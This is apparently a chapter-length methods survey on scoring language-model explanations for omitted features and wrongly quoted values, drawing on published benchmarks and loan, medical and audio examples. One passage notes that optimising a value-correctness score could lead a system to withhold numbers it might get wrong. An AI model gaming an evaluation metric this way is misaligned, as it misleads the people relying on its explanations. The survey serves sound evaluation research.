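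Kraisingkorn, Pachtrachai and Modecrua (2026), in *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models*, found a similar sameness in the rationales of language models trained on shoppers' histories to predict whether a customer will use a coupon. They also measured how writing a rationale first affected the predictions. For each prediction, they read the model's probability of "yes" both immediately and after it had written a rationale of two to four sentences.

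Each dataset had one especially informative feature. For a Southeast Asian grocery chain, it was how often the customer had redeemed coupons before. For a US grocery dataset, it was the track record of the coupon campaign. The models trained to write rationales rarely mentioned it:

| | Southeast Asia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Rationales examined | 2,000 | 2,318 |
| Rationales that cite the feature | 17% | 0.2% |
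| Rationales that begin with one of the three commonest openings | 19% | 33% |
| Rank correlation of feature and prediction, no rationale | 0.716 | 0.790 |
| Rank correlation of feature and prediction, after a rationale | 0.305 | 0.456 |

In the US data, 0.2% is about five rationales. The common openings were mostly about price sensitivity, whatever the customer's profile. The predictions also got worse, as measured by AUC, the chance that a model gives a customer who used the coupon a higher score than one who did not. AUC fell from 0.721 to 0.584 in the first dataset and from 0.790 to 0.698 in the second.

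These results make a low mention rate harder to interpret. The models' predictions followed the informative feature less closely when the models wrote a rationale first, so omitting that feature from the rationale was partly accurate. However, the US predictions still had a correlation of 0.456 with the campaign's track record, which almost no rationale mentioned.

Another model, trained on examples of the same task that put the answer first and gave no rationale, did much better on the US data. Its correlation with the track record fell only slightly, from 0.739 to 0.720, and its most common openings cited that feature. Only 10% of its rationales used one of the top three openings. Kraisingkorn and colleagues say only that the omissions and stock phrases accompanied the loss of accuracy, because they did not manipulate either one to test for a cause.

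They recommend that anyone running such a system collect about 2,000 rationales and compute the share that begin with one of the three most common openings. This check is easy, but it detects repeated wording, not repeated features. A system could vary its first sentence and still list the same two features for every customer.

### Opposing evidence and missing findings

Explanations tend to mention features that support the answer and omit those that count against it. Patil measured this with DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight language model, which labelled about 102,000 texts and explained each label. Patil used a separate linear classifier to identify the important words, calculating each word's contribution as its weight in the text multiplied by the classifier's coefficient for the label. The words with the largest positive contributions were treated as supporting evidence and those with the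 largest negative contributions as contradicting evidence, up to five of each. Coverage is the share of each group that the explanation mentions.

| Texts | DeepSeek-R1's label | Supporting words covered | Contradicting words covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of companies, films and other entities | correct | 0.515 | 0.120 |
| | wrong | 0.302 | 0.211 |
| News articles | correct | 0.534 | 0.154 |
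| | wrong | 0.472 | 0.247 |
| Film reviews | correct | 0.277 | 0.130 |
| | wrong | 0.212 | 0.198 |

For correctly labelled news articles, the explanations left out 47% of the supporting words and 85% of the contradicting ones. The contradicting words were relevant to DeepSeek-R1. When Patil removed them from the news articles, the model's accuracy was 87.7%, compared with 85.4% when random words were removed.

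The table also shows that explanations of wrong labels cover more contradicting words. Patil suggests that these explanations highlight misleading cues in the text. A simpler possibility is that they cite evidence for the label DeepSeek-R1 chose, as explanations of correct labels do. The experiment defines support relative to the label that the linear classifier predicts, so when DeepSeek-R1 chooses the wrong label and the linear classifier chooses the right one, words that favour DeepSeek-R1's label count as contradicting.

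Under either reading, the main lesson for measurement is to count harmful and favourable features separately. In the loan example, a single omission rate doesn't distinguish a missing harmful feature from a missing favourable one. An explanation that lists an applicant's two missed payments but not her long account history is one-sided, even if every statement in it is true.

Averages can also hide a single serious omission. In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) gave language models 20 published case reports from a Boston hospital and asked them, among other tasks, to analyse the laboratory findings and explain how they related to the patient's symptoms. One patient with adenocarcinoma, a type of cancer, had a markedly raised lactate level, which can mean that tissues are short of oxygen. The model reported most of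 the patient's laboratory results but omitted this one. If there had been 20 results and the model had omitted only the lactate, its coverage would have been 95%.

The models omitted other important facts when asked to put events in order. One timeline for a patient with opioid use disorder left out the history of oxycodone and cocaine use. Another, by GPT-4o, described a man with bruising, leg weakness and tooth loss but did not mention his gastric bypass six years earlier. One physician called this omission crucial because the bypass helps explain the diagnosis. The two other physicians whose comments are shown marked errors in the timing of visits instead.

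The seven medically trained annotators who assessed the outputs often disagreed in this way. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average agreement was 0.272 for the type of error and 0.347 for its risk. The error categories mostly concerned unsupported statements, so the physician who spotted the missing bypass filed it under "Other Unsupported". A list of required findings for each case, agreed in advance, would have made the omission much easier to count. The case shows that models can omit a raised lactate, but Kim and colleagues did not measure how often they do.

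An explanation can omit a value only if the record contains it. In *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026), lactate was one of the most influential features overall but was missing from 81.5% of the test rows. Counting every explanation without lactate as an omission would have made the language model look far worse than it was. The denominator of the omission rate should include only cases that have a value, and a statement that the value is missing is a separate kind of claim.

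In the same study, a small language model explained why a classifier had rated patients as likely or unlikely to die. Zhu and colleagues compared the factors in each explanation with the three largest SHAP values, using the Jaccard index:

- Jaccard index = features on both lists / features on at least one list

If an explanation gives three factors and one is among the top three SHAP features, the index is 1/5, or 0.2. The average index was 0.171, and half of the explanations shared no feature with the SHAP list. A four-step version mentioned patient-specific data more often, in 85.7% of cases rather than 64.3%, but its average index was 0.077. So mentioning patient data more often did not mean naming more of the features that drove the classifier. The comparison covers only 14 patients, and the confidence intervals for the two averages overlap.

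### Controlling for length

A longer explanation has more chances to mention any given feature. If an explainer picks features at random from a record with 20, it will leave out 80% of the important ones on average when it mentions four, but only 40% when it mentions 12. In the voice comparisons, CoLMbo-SV cited about 100 numbers per report and the trained version of Qwen2-Audio about 16, so some of the difference in their coverage may come from length.

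In the extreme case, an explanation repeats the whole input. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) prove in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* that this strategy gets a perfect score on a test that only checks whether important words appear, although it doesn't show the reader which words are important.

The simplest way to control for length is to ask for a fixed number of features, such as the three most important, and count any extra ones. If the number isn't fixed, the evaluator can report how many features each explanation mentions alongside the omission rate, and compare explanations that mention the same number. The Jaccard index penalizes unnecessary features because each one enlarges the denominator. The shuffled control also accounts for length, since the real and shuffled scores come from the same text. In the four-applicant example, an explainer that mentioned all four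 features every time would have an omission rate of zero and a lift of zero.

Siegel and colleagues propose a score that covers several lengths at once. They treat a mention as a prediction that a feature is important and compute two rates:

- hit rate = important features mentioned / all important features
- false-mention rate = unimportant features mentioned / all unimportant features

In their experiments, the features are random words inserted into a question, and a word is important if it changes the model's answer. They ask for explanations under five length instructions, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive", with one setting that gives no instruction. Each setting yields one pair of rates, which they plot as a point. Their score, F-AUROC, is the area under the outer boundary of these points. It ranges from 0.5, when mentions carry no information about importance, to 1. Mentioning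 more words regardless of importance doesn't raise the score, because both rates rise together.

This score does not replace the shuffled control when the features are the same in every case. In the four-applicant example, each explainer mentions six of the eight important features and two of the eight unimportant ones, for a hit rate of 0.75 and a false-mention rate of 0.25. The score therefore does not distinguish the template from the explainer that varies. Siegel and colleagues avoid the problem by inserting random words, which a fixed list could not cover.

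## Checking the values an explanation quotes

An explanation can mention every important feature and still quote the wrong numbers. To measure value correctness, an evaluator compares the quoted value *q* with the true value *t* in each row that has both. Three measures are common, and which of two systems scores better can depend on the measure used.

### Match rate, normalised error and correlation

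- match rate = quoted values within the tolerance / all quoted values
- normalised error = mean of |*q* − *t*| / mean of |*c* − *t*|, where *c* is the median of the true values
- Pearson correlation = Σ(*q* − *q̄*)(*t* − *t̄*) / √(Σ(*q* − *q̄*)² × Σ(*t* − *t̄*)²), where *q̄* and *t̄* are the means

The match rate measures how often a reader can rely on a quoted number. The normalised error divides the error of the quoted numbers by the constant-predictor floor, which is the error from stating the median for every case. A result of 1 or more means that a reader would do at least as well with the median. The correlation measures whether the quoted values rise and fall with the true ones. Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks, so it depends only on the order of the values.

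Suppose five applicants have debt ratios of 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60%, and three explainers quote a ratio for each of them.

| Explainer | Quoted values | Match rate (within 5%) | Normalised error | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 10 every time | 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 | 0 | 0.83 | 1 | 1 |
| Always says 40 | 40, 40, 40, 40, 40 | 0.2 | 1.00 | undefined | undefined |
| Misplaces one decimal point | 20, 30, 40, 50, 600 | 0.8 | 9.00 | 0.74 | 1 |

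The explainer that adds 10 has a perfect correlation even though it is wrong about every applicant. Its average error is 10 points, which is 0.83 times the floor of 12. The explainer that always gives 40 has a higher match rate because one applicant has a ratio of 40. Its correlation is undefined because its values never vary, which makes the denominator zero. The last explainer gets four of five numbers exactly right, but the one wrong number makes its average error nine times the floor.

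An evaluator who reports only one measure can therefore favour any of these explainers. Reporting the number of distinct values quoted also helps, since that number is one for the explainer that always quotes 40.

The choice of *c* matters when the true values are skewed. Suppose four applicants have no missed payments and one has five. If *c* is the mean, which is 1, an explainer that always outputs "no missed payments" has a normalised error of 0.63 and wrongly appears to use its input. If *c* is the median, which is 0, the normalised error is 1, as it should be. No constant has a smaller average error than the median, so a system that repeats one number can never score below 1.

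The floor should also be calculated only from the cases for which the explainer gave a number. If it quotes a ratio only for the applicants at 30, 40 and 50%, the floor is 6.7, not the 12 for all applicants. An average error of 8 is then 1.2 times the floor, which is worse than always guessing the median. Dividing by 12 instead would give 0.67 and make the quoted values look useful.

### Match rates and tolerances in practice

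In *CaTS-Bench*, Zhou, Yashwante and colleagues (2025) used match rates to test models that describe time series, such as air quality readings or border crossings. The models received the raw numbers and a plot, but no summary statistics. The researchers checked what share of the means, minima and maxima stated in the models' descriptions were within 5% of the true values.

GPT-4o got 99.8% of its stated maxima right, which can be read directly from the series, and 92.1% of its stated means, which have to be calculated. The open model QwenVL got only 49.6% of means right, but 98.5% in a version that wrote and ran code to calculate them. Its BLEU score against a human-edited description was 0.060 in both versions, so a comparison of wording would not have shown the improvement.

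Zhou and colleagues do not penalise a model for leaving a statistic out, so their match rate measures only whether what the model states is correct. *CaTS-Bench* separately scores how many of the numbers in the human-edited description a model reproduces, using a score weighted towards recall.

The right tolerance depends on what a difference in the number would mean. *Beyond Top-K* (2026), which describes a system for finding answers in documents, allows a difference of only 0.5%. This margin accepts 48,964.9 for 48,964.89 but rejects 18,942 for 48,964. Before comparing numbers, the paper's checker converts the Indian units lakh and crore and reads figures in parentheses as negative.

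*Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026), another study of time-series descriptions, sets a tolerance for each statistic. It allows an absolute error of 0.1 for the strength of a seasonal pattern and a relative error of 20% for some measures of spread. Absolute tolerances suit quantities that can be close to zero, because a relative tolerance would then allow almost no error.

The same study averages precision only over descriptions with at least one recognised claim, but recall over all 2,000 descriptions. A model that usually states nothing can therefore have high precision, and its omissions show up only in its recall and coverage.

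### Five audio models against the constant-predictor floor

The AcoustiClaim benchmark applies all of these safeguards except the match rate. Lin and colleagues asked four open-weight audio models and one closed model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, for ten acoustic quantities. They used five types of prompt: a request for a free description, a request for numbers, a list of the quantities with their units, a template, and a worked example.

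A cell is one combination of model, quantity, way of asking and set of recordings, and it counts only if the model gave a number for at least 25 clips. There are 250 possible cells for the mixtures of two talkers, but only 175 for the meetings, because three quantities have no usable reference there. Fewer than half of these 425 cells met the 25-clip threshold.

| | Mixtures | Meetings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
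| Cells with numbers for at least 25 clips | 129 | 78 | 207 |
| Fewer than five distinct values | 38 | 11 | 49 |
| Cells with a rank correlation | 91 | 67 | 158 |
| Correlation above 0.3 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Error below the constant-predictor floor | 0 | 3 | 3 |

In 49 of the 207 cells, the model gave fewer than five different answers across all its clips. In 155 of the remaining 158, always stating the median would have been at least as accurate as the model.

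Of the eight cells with a Spearman correlation above 0.3, three are less convincing than the rest. They belong to open-weight models, which used only 6 to 13 distinct values in those cells and had errors above the floor. The other five are all for Gemini's statements about pitch. Gemini's highest correlation was 0.629, for average pitch in the meetings, and its error there was 0.78 to 0.81 of the floor, depending on how the researchers asked. For the other five meeting quantities, no correlation exceeded 0.14.

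Lin and colleagues chose the 0.3 threshold themselves, and only three of the eight cells have a 95% confidence interval entirely above it. Still, chance alone is unlikely to explain all eight, because only about 0.3 cells would be expected to pass if the models had used nothing from their inputs. More cells might have passed with a better parser, since this one missed some claims, as discussed earlier.

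The researchers trained their own system on similar mixtures, and it did much better on some quantities, so the poor results are not because the task is impossible. For the voice quantities below, they tested this system on clean versions of the clips.

| Quantity | Spearman correlation | Normalised error |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.972 | 0.198 |
| Jitter (variation in the length of vocal cycles) | 0.809 | 0.709 |
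| Average pitch | 0.434 | 0.876 |
| Shimmer | 0.481 | 1.082 |
| Pitch variation | 0.165 | 1.037 |

Shimmer has a higher correlation than average pitch but a worse error. The system's shimmer values put the recordings in roughly the right order, but they are so far off that guessing the median every time would be closer on average. A simple linear model using the same audio encoder had a similar correlation (0.528) and an error below the floor (0.927). This suggests that the encoder contained usable information about shimmer that the system did not turn into accurate numbers.

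The error also depends on which values a system states. When the researchers withheld the 27% of values their system was least confident about, the average error on the mixtures fell for all ten quantities. Withholding values at random changed the average error by at most 0.6%. So an evaluator comparing two systems' errors also needs to know how often each system states a value.

### When differences between speakers carry a correlation

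A model can have a high correlation for pitch just by recognising whether a voice is generally high or low. Suppose a test has three recordings from each of two speakers:

| | True pitch (Hz) | Quoted pitch (Hz) |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker A | 100, 110, 120 | 115, 100, 115 |
| Speaker B | 200, 210, 220 | 215, 200, 215 |

The Pearson correlation over all six recordings is 0.98, but the quoted values don't show which of a speaker's recordings has the higher pitch. To measure this, the evaluator subtracts each speaker's average from both the true and the quoted values and correlates the differences, which in this example gives exactly zero.

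Lin and colleagues ran this control on their own system. The correlation for average pitch fell from 0.434 to 0.093, so most of the original correlation came from differences between speakers. For jitter, it fell only from 0.809 to 0.646, so the system also tracked differences between recordings of the same person.

The control was not run on the five models in the benchmark. Gemini's correlation of 0.629 for pitch could therefore reflect close measurement of each clip or mainly a distinction between high and low voices. Making that distinction still requires using information from the recording, but it is a much weaker ability than measuring pitch.

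The same problem can arise in the loan example. If the test set mixes mortgages with small consumer loans, incomes may differ so much between the two groups that an explainer could get a high correlation by guessing income from the loan type alone. Pooling features makes the problem worse. Incomes are in the tens of thousands and debt ratios are below 1, so the correlation over both together would be close to 1 even if the explainer guessed every value within a plausible range. An evaluator should compute correlations separately for each feature, and within each group if the cases fall into obvious groups.

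### CoLMbo-SV and its numerical-grounding score

In CoLMbo-SV, the voice-comparison system that Baali and colleagues presented in September 2026, one component converts each voice into a list of numbers that helps tell speakers apart but has no direct meaning for a reader. Separate software measures 18 named quantities in each recording, such as average pitch and background noise. A language model receives both, with the measurements as text, and writes a report that ends in a verdict.

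The numerical-grounding score is the share of numbers in the reports that match a measurement within 0.5 or 5%. Each system wrote reports on the same 600 pairs of recordings.

| System | Numbers matched | Reports with every number matched | Reports with at least half matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLMbo-SV | 82.0% | 0.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2-Audio, trained on the same data | 67.1% | 16.2% | 80.8% |
| Qwen2-Audio, untrained | 6.8% | 17.5% | 56.7% |

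CoLMbo-SV has the best match rate, at 82%, but the lowest share of wholly correct reports. Baali and colleagues attribute the low share to length, since each report cites about 100 numbers and fails if even one is unmatched. A typical CoLMbo-SV report contains about 18 unmatched numbers. A typical report from the trained Qwen2-Audio cites about 16 numbers, of which about five are unmatched.

Length accounts for only part of the difference. If each of Qwen2-Audio's 16 numbers had an independent 67.1% chance of matching, only about 0.2% of its reports would be wholly correct, not 16.2%. So its errors must be concentrated in some of the reports, which matters to someone deciding whether to trust a single one.

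The untrained model's results also show the effect of pooling. If 56.7% of its reports have at least half their numbers matched, the match rate averaged over reports must be at least 28%. A match rate of 6.8% is possible only if the calculation pools the numbers from all reports, which lets a few reports with many wrong numbers dominate the total. An evaluator can avoid this by also averaging the match rate over reports.

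CoLMbo-SV has an advantage in this comparison because the same software produces both the measurements it reads and the reference values for the score, while the Qwen2-Audio models in the table have to work from the sound. CoLMbo-SV's score depended heavily on receiving the measurements as text.

### Matching a number to the feature it describes

The checker inflates the score because it accepts any number close to any measurement from either recording. In the loan example, the applicant has an income of $42,000, a debt ratio of 0.38, one missed payment and an account age of six years.

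| Claim in the explanation | Matches any recorded value | Matches the named feature |
|---|---|---|
| "an income of $42,000" | yes | yes |
| "a debt ratio of 0.38" | yes | yes |
| "six missed payments" | yes (account age) | no |
| "an account only one year old" | yes (missed payments) | no |

The match rate is 1.0 with the loose rule and 0.5 with the strict one. The two wrong claims would harm the applicant because they describe a reliable borrower as a new customer who often misses payments.

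The chance of an accidental match grows with the number of recorded values and the width of the tolerance. The loan example has four values, and CoLMbo-SV has 36 and always allows an error of up to 0.5. Any number that matches the value of its own feature also passes the loose rule, so the share of correctly quoted measurements is at most 82%. Finding the exact share would require checking the reports again.

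The loose rule also misses values swapped between the two speakers. One report that Baali and colleagues print gives a harmonics-to-noise ratio of 10.50 dB for one recording and 11.90 dB for the other. Swapping these values would reverse which voice the report describes as clearer without changing the score. The researchers used a second language model to find such reversals when preparing training data, but the 82% comes from number matching alone.

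Even a checker that compared each number with the right feature and speaker would miss some swaps because the tolerance is too wide. The same report gives average pitches of 113.24 and 116.56 Hz, which differ by only 3%, so either value would pass for the other with a 5% tolerance. When an explanation compares two values, the tolerance should be smaller than the difference between them.

Two other papers report the same weakness in their evaluations. *PlotPick* (2026), a tool for reading numbers off scientific charts, compares unlabelled sets of numbers, so it does not check whether a value belongs to the right series. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026), a study of invented numbers in financial summaries, notes that a made-up value may match an unrelated number in the source by coincidence.

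The loose rule is still useful as a separate test for invented numbers, because a figure that appears nowhere in the input needs to be accounted for. *Beyond Top-K* reports both a groundedness score, which checks whether every figure in an answer appears in the text the system read, and an accuracy score, which checks whether the answer gives the right figure. An answer that quotes last year's revenue instead of this year's could pass the groundedness check but fail the accuracy check.

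### Types of numeric error

A match rate counts errors without showing what kind they are. In *Characterizing Multimodal Long-form Summarization*, Cao, Raman and colleagues (2024) classified the numeric errors in summaries of US companies' annual reports. The reports averaged about 17,000 words and 480 numbers. For each of three models, the lead author checked the numbers in summaries of 20 reports.

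| Type of error | Example | Claude 2.0 | Claude 2.1 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated number | A net income of $39 million that has no source in the report | 0.81% | 0.79% | 0% |
| Arithmetic error | Loans of $300 million and $250 million add up to "$600 million" | 1.21% | 0.40% | 0% |
| Rounding error | A figure rounded to the wrong value | 0.40% | 1.19% | 1.64% |
| Context mismatch | A profit of $75 million becomes a debt of $75 million | 2.43% | 1.59% | 3.28% |

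The most common type of error for all three models was context mismatch, where the number appears in the report but means something else there. Searching only for the number would miss all of these errors.

That search would also reject many numbers that have a legitimate source. About a quarter of the numbers in Claude 2.0's summaries did not appear in the report, but 86% of these came from a simple operation such as rounding or taking a difference. In the loan example, an explanation might say that a debt ratio of 38% is "six points above average". Neither the prompt nor the record contains the six, so a checker has to recompute it from the ratio and the average.

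Cao and colleagues' procedure avoids both mistakes. For each number in a summary, they extracted every sentence of the report that contained it in any format, such as 1,000,000 or 1M. An annotator then checked whether any of these sentences used the number in the same sense. If none did, the annotator searched the whole report before recording an error. Cao and colleagues tried to automate this judgement with GPT-4, but it was not accurate enough.

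The rates are rough because the sample is small. They are consistent with about 250 checked numbers for each Claude model and 122 for GPT-4, so no entry in the table represents more than six errors. The total error rates for Claude 2.0 (6.48%) and GPT-4 (5.74%) are also higher than the sums of the rates for their four error types.

Judging context can be difficult even for a person. The paper's table illustrates context mismatch with a summary stating that marketplace subscriptions made up 89% of revenue in 2018. But the sentence quoted from the report gives 89% for both 2018 and 2017, so the summary appears to be correct. A second annotator would help catch such cases.

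The four types of error need different remedies. A calculator can prevent arithmetic and rounding errors, as the code-writing version of QwenVL suggests. A search of the input can find many fabricated numbers. Detecting a context mismatch requires checking the number against the feature, person and period in the sentence.

### Value agreement in explanations of tabular predictions

When the feature values are in the prompt, language models quote most of them correctly. In 2024, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues scored explanations of SHAP tables on three measures, each calculated as the number of correct items divided by the number extracted from the explanation. Rank agreement is for the order of importance, sign agreement is for the direction of influence, and value agreement is for the quoted feature values. Value agreement excludes values that the explanation doesn't state. The ranges below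 come from four runs on 60 cases.

| Writer | Value agreement | Sign agreement | Rank agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.962–0.987 | 0.983–0.987 | 0.904–0.975 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.994–1.000 | 0.962 | 0.820–0.829 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.982–0.984 | 0.983–0.988 | 0.879–0.908 |
| Mistral Large | 0.981–0.989 | 0.983–0.996 | 0.838–0.867 |
| Members of the research team | 0.933–0.954 | 0.971–0.975 | 0.936–0.966 |

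The human writers had the lowest value agreement. The score counts only exact matches, and they had been told to avoid overly precise numbers, so some of their apparent errors may just be rounding. Setting a tolerance for each feature would separate rounding from misreading.

The three scores should not be combined into one, because Llama 3 70B had the highest value agreement but the lowest rank agreement. Replacing a short prompt with a longer one that explained the task in detail raised rank agreement by 0.13 to 0.19 for the four models, but value agreement changed by at most 0.05 and fell slightly for one model.

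The revision system in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* shows how far such scores can rise when a model corrects its text repeatedly. On 100 explanations, the best results came from Claude Sonnet 4.5:

| | Before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Rank agreement | 0.905 | 0.990 |
| Sign agreement | 0.958 | 1.000 |
| Value agreement | 0.990 | 0.998 |
| Explanations with at least one error | 30 | 3 |

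Most of the improvement was in rank because value agreement was already close to 1. The researchers also chose to start from the worst of four sets of explanations to leave room for improvement. Some of the gain may come from wording that is easier to extract, as discussed earlier.

One value error remained after every revision because the checker's feedback said that the value for an applicant's savings was wrong but didn't give the correct one. Versions of the system whose feedback stated what the table contained corrected all the value errors in the credit dataset.

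By 2026, the remaining value errors were few but unevenly distributed. Van den Bulck and colleagues found that all five of their models quoted at least 90% of values correctly on every dataset. GPT-4o mini reached 94.6% on the Saudi employee data when the prompt included the employees' sex, age and health problems. Without these attributes, it made the substitution error described earlier, giving the most common value instead of the true one, in 20 of 38 cases, up from 6 with them included. Its value accuracy fell from 95.6% to 84.2% for women and from 94.8% to 81.5% for employees aged 21 to 30.

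These errors are a small-scale version of constant prediction. The typical value is right for most people, so a model that quotes it by default can have a high match rate while misdescribing people who differ from the majority. Computing match rates for each feature and group, separately for people with unusual values, reveals these errors.

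## Why qualitative wording escapes error checks

The high match rates in recent studies cover only the numbers that explanations quote. If an explanation gives a debt ratio of 0.83 instead of 0.38, a checker can find the error. If it calls the same ratio "moderate", most checkers don't flag it, for three reasons. The score's denominator excludes claims without numbers. "Moderate" is true of a wide range of values. And because the explanation doesn't define that range, few values clearly contradict it.

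### How missing numbers raise a score

Suppose two systems each explain ten loan decisions. System A quotes a debt ratio in every explanation, and seven of the ten ratios are correct. System B quotes a ratio in only two explanations, both correctly, and describes the ratio as "moderate" in the other eight.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Ratios quoted | 10 | 2 |
| Ratios quoted correctly | 7 | 2 |
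| Ratios called "moderate" | 0 | 8 |
| Correct ratios / quoted ratios | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Correct ratios / all cases | 0.70 | 0.20 |

A's explanations give a correct ratio for seven applicants and B's for only two. Yet B has a perfect score in the fourth row, which shows what "value correctness" usually refers to.

B's score is also weak evidence that B reads ratios more accurately. If B had a 70% chance of getting each ratio right, it would get both right 49% of the time. With two correct out of two, a 95% confidence interval for B's accuracy runs from about 16% to 100%.

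Leaving out numbers at random makes a score less reliable but doesn't change its expected value. The score rises when the omitted values would have been wrong. If A replaced its three wrong ratios with "moderate", its score would go from 7/10 to 7/7 with no more correct numbers. Quoting an eleventh ratio after getting seven of ten correct would also lower A's expected score if that ratio had less than a 70% chance of being right. Training a system to maximise this score could therefore teach it to quote only the values it is most likely to get right.

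A system that never quoted a number would have no score, because the formula would divide zero by zero. Reporting the value-statement rate next to the score is enough to distinguish A from B here, since their rates are 1.0 and 0.2.

### What makes "moderate" true or false

The denominator is only part of the problem. Even a checker that tried to score B's eight "moderate" claims would rarely find an error.

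Suppose "moderate" covers debt ratios from 0.20 to 0.45. With a 5% tolerance, a quoted ratio of 0.38 is correct only if the true ratio is between about 0.36 and 0.40. "Moderate" covers a range more than six times as wide. If applicants' ratios were spread evenly between 0 and 0.60, an explainer that ignored the record would be right about 6% of the time if it always quoted 0.38 and about 42% of the time if it always wrote "moderate". The second figure would be higher if most applicants had ratios near the middle.

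In practice, the explanation doesn't give the limits, and readers may set them differently. Here are three readers who each have a reasonable idea of what "moderate" means:

| True debt ratio | Reader 1 (0.20–0.36) | Reader 2 (0.20–0.45) | Reader 3 (0.30–0.50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | false | false | false |
| 0.25 | true | true | false |
| 0.33 | true | true | true |
| 0.38 | false | true | true |
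| 0.48 | false | false | true |
| 0.70 | false | false | false |

All three readers reject "moderate" only when the ratio is below 0.20 or above 0.50. For any ratio in between, someone defending the explanation can point to a reading of the word that makes the explanation true. Philosophers call a word vague when it has borderline cases like these, where competent speakers can disagree without misusing the word.

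Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison group. A ratio of 0.38 might be moderate among all applicants but high among accepted ones. An example narrative from Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues describes a football team's attempts on goal as "relatively low, with only 8 attempts compared to the average". The narrative omits the average, which the SHAP table in the prompt gave as 12.3. A checker with that table can confirm that 8 is below average, but whether it is far enough below to call "relatively low" is a matter of judgement.

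Some qualitative wording is easier to refute. "Above average", "rising" and "no missed payments" have precise conditions that can be quickly checked against the record. Vaguer phrases can also be clearly false when the values are extreme, as "limited external offers" was in the Saudi employee data.

### Blind spots in published procedures

Several published procedures pass over qualitative claims, usually for a sensible reason.

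Value agreement, as described earlier, excludes blanks. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues don't treat every missing value as a fault, because their prompt lets the writing model choose which values to present. Excluding blanks is fair to the model, but it means value agreement can't compare two models that choose different values.

Baali and colleagues compute the numerical-grounding score for CoLMbo-SV and competing systems only over reports that cite at least one number. A system that wrote 599 reports without numbers and one report with a single correct number would score a perfect 1.0. CoLMbo-SV is far from this case, with about 100 numbers per report, but the rule could inflate the score of a system that rarely cites any.

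They rely on numbers because a fixed rule can check them without trusting another model's judgement. The language model that screened their training data for reversed comparisons also looked for unsupported claims about a speaker's dialect, sex or voice quality. The score includes no such check, so a report could wrongly call a voice "breathy" without lowering its score.

A benchmark can also leave errors in qualitative wording out of its test cases. *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can find and classify nine types of factual error that another model planted in sentences from human-written reviews of scientific papers. The screening instructions allow a "Number" error only in sentences that contain an explicit numeric value, and rule out those that express quantity only through words such as "several", "many" or "large".

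The rule makes sense for planting errors, since a number can only be changed if the text contains one. But this means good scores on the Number category don't show whether a detector would notice a reviewer writing "several baselines" about a paper that has one. Some misleading descriptions of quantity may belong to other categories, such as Hyperbole or Overgeneralization.

Results for those categories suggest that exaggerated wording is harder to identify than a wrong number. When the researchers asked general-purpose models to name the type of error in a review, the models did relatively well on Number and on Entity, which covers wrong names. Several scored close to zero on some of the less concrete types, including Hyperbole. Training on examples raised the Hyperbole score to 0.72 for whole reviews and 0.87 for single sentences, where 1 is perfect. So models can learn to recognise exaggeration,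 at least when a language model inserted it.

In other studies, a judge reads the qualitative claims but applies a lenient standard. In *TRIAGE*, Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to read intensive-care records and write separate arguments for survival and for death before estimating a patient's risk. They then used a language-model judge to look for invented evidence and found that 1.3% of the arguments cited a feature or value missing from the record.

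The judge is instructed to be lenient. It should ignore rounding, broad ranges and mild exaggeration, and accept interpretations such as "stable" or "adequate oxygenation" if the measurements reasonably support them. It should object if an argument describes a trend that is clearly the opposite of the recorded one, or cites a treatment that is not in the record. The 1.3% is therefore an estimate of serious fabrication. An argument that called a slowly worsening patient "stable" might pass, and the figure doesn't measure how often that happens.

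Jang and colleagues used a stricter scale for another purpose. They removed some of the measurements that an argument had cited, had the model write the argument again, and asked a judge to rate how much of each original statement remained, from 1 (fully retained) to 5 (absent). A passage that repeated a finding such as "creatinine remains normal" without any of the original values got a worse score than one that included at least some of them. So a judge can be told to distinguish a claim with its number from the same claim without it.

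### The case for using words

Requiring a number for every feature would make many explanations worse. *From XAI to Stories* (Lukassen, Herrmann et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that forecasts a household's energy use. A SHAP table might list +0.23 for last week's consumption and −0.15 for the week of the year. Most homeowners would learn more from a sentence saying that last week's high usage pushed the forecast up and that demand is usually lower at this time of year.

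Doctors need interpretation as well as values. In *TRIAGE*, a separate ten-point rubric for clinical reasoning gives up to four points for a summary of the patient's condition. The best summaries include descriptions that the record supports, such as "persistent hypotension". An argument that names abnormal values without explaining why they matter can't get full credit. "Persistent hypotension" combines many blood-pressure readings into one clinically useful statement, and replacing it with the last reading would omit that the low blood pressure had lasted.

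An explanation shouldn't lose marks just for using qualitative wording, but standards designed to allow good interpretation may also let empty wording through. Lukassen and colleagues had two language models score the accuracy of 660 explanations from 1 to 5. The researchers defined accuracy as agreement with the attribution values in the prompt, requiring correct signs and approximate magnitudes. Some explanations came from prompts that contained no attribution values.

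| Attribution values in the prompt | Average accuracy score |
|---|---|
| From LIME, another attribution method | 4.57 |
| From SHAP | 4.53 |
| None | 4.49 |

The judges scored explanations written without attribution values almost as highly for accuracy as the others, and the differences were not statistically significant. Yet these explanations could have reported the values correctly only by guessing. The judges may have scored them highly because they had no attribution values that contradicted the explanations. They may also have given credit for agreement with other material in the prompt, such as the forecast and the feature values. A high accuracy score is therefore poor evidence that an explanation conveys the attributions.

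### How often numbers are missing

Of the AcoustiClaim outputs, 55.6% yielded no value. The free-description prompt, which didn't require a number, explains only part of this, because it produced a fifth of all outputs. Even if none of the free descriptions contained a number, the parser must have found no value in at least 44% of the outputs from the other four prompts, all of which called for numbers.

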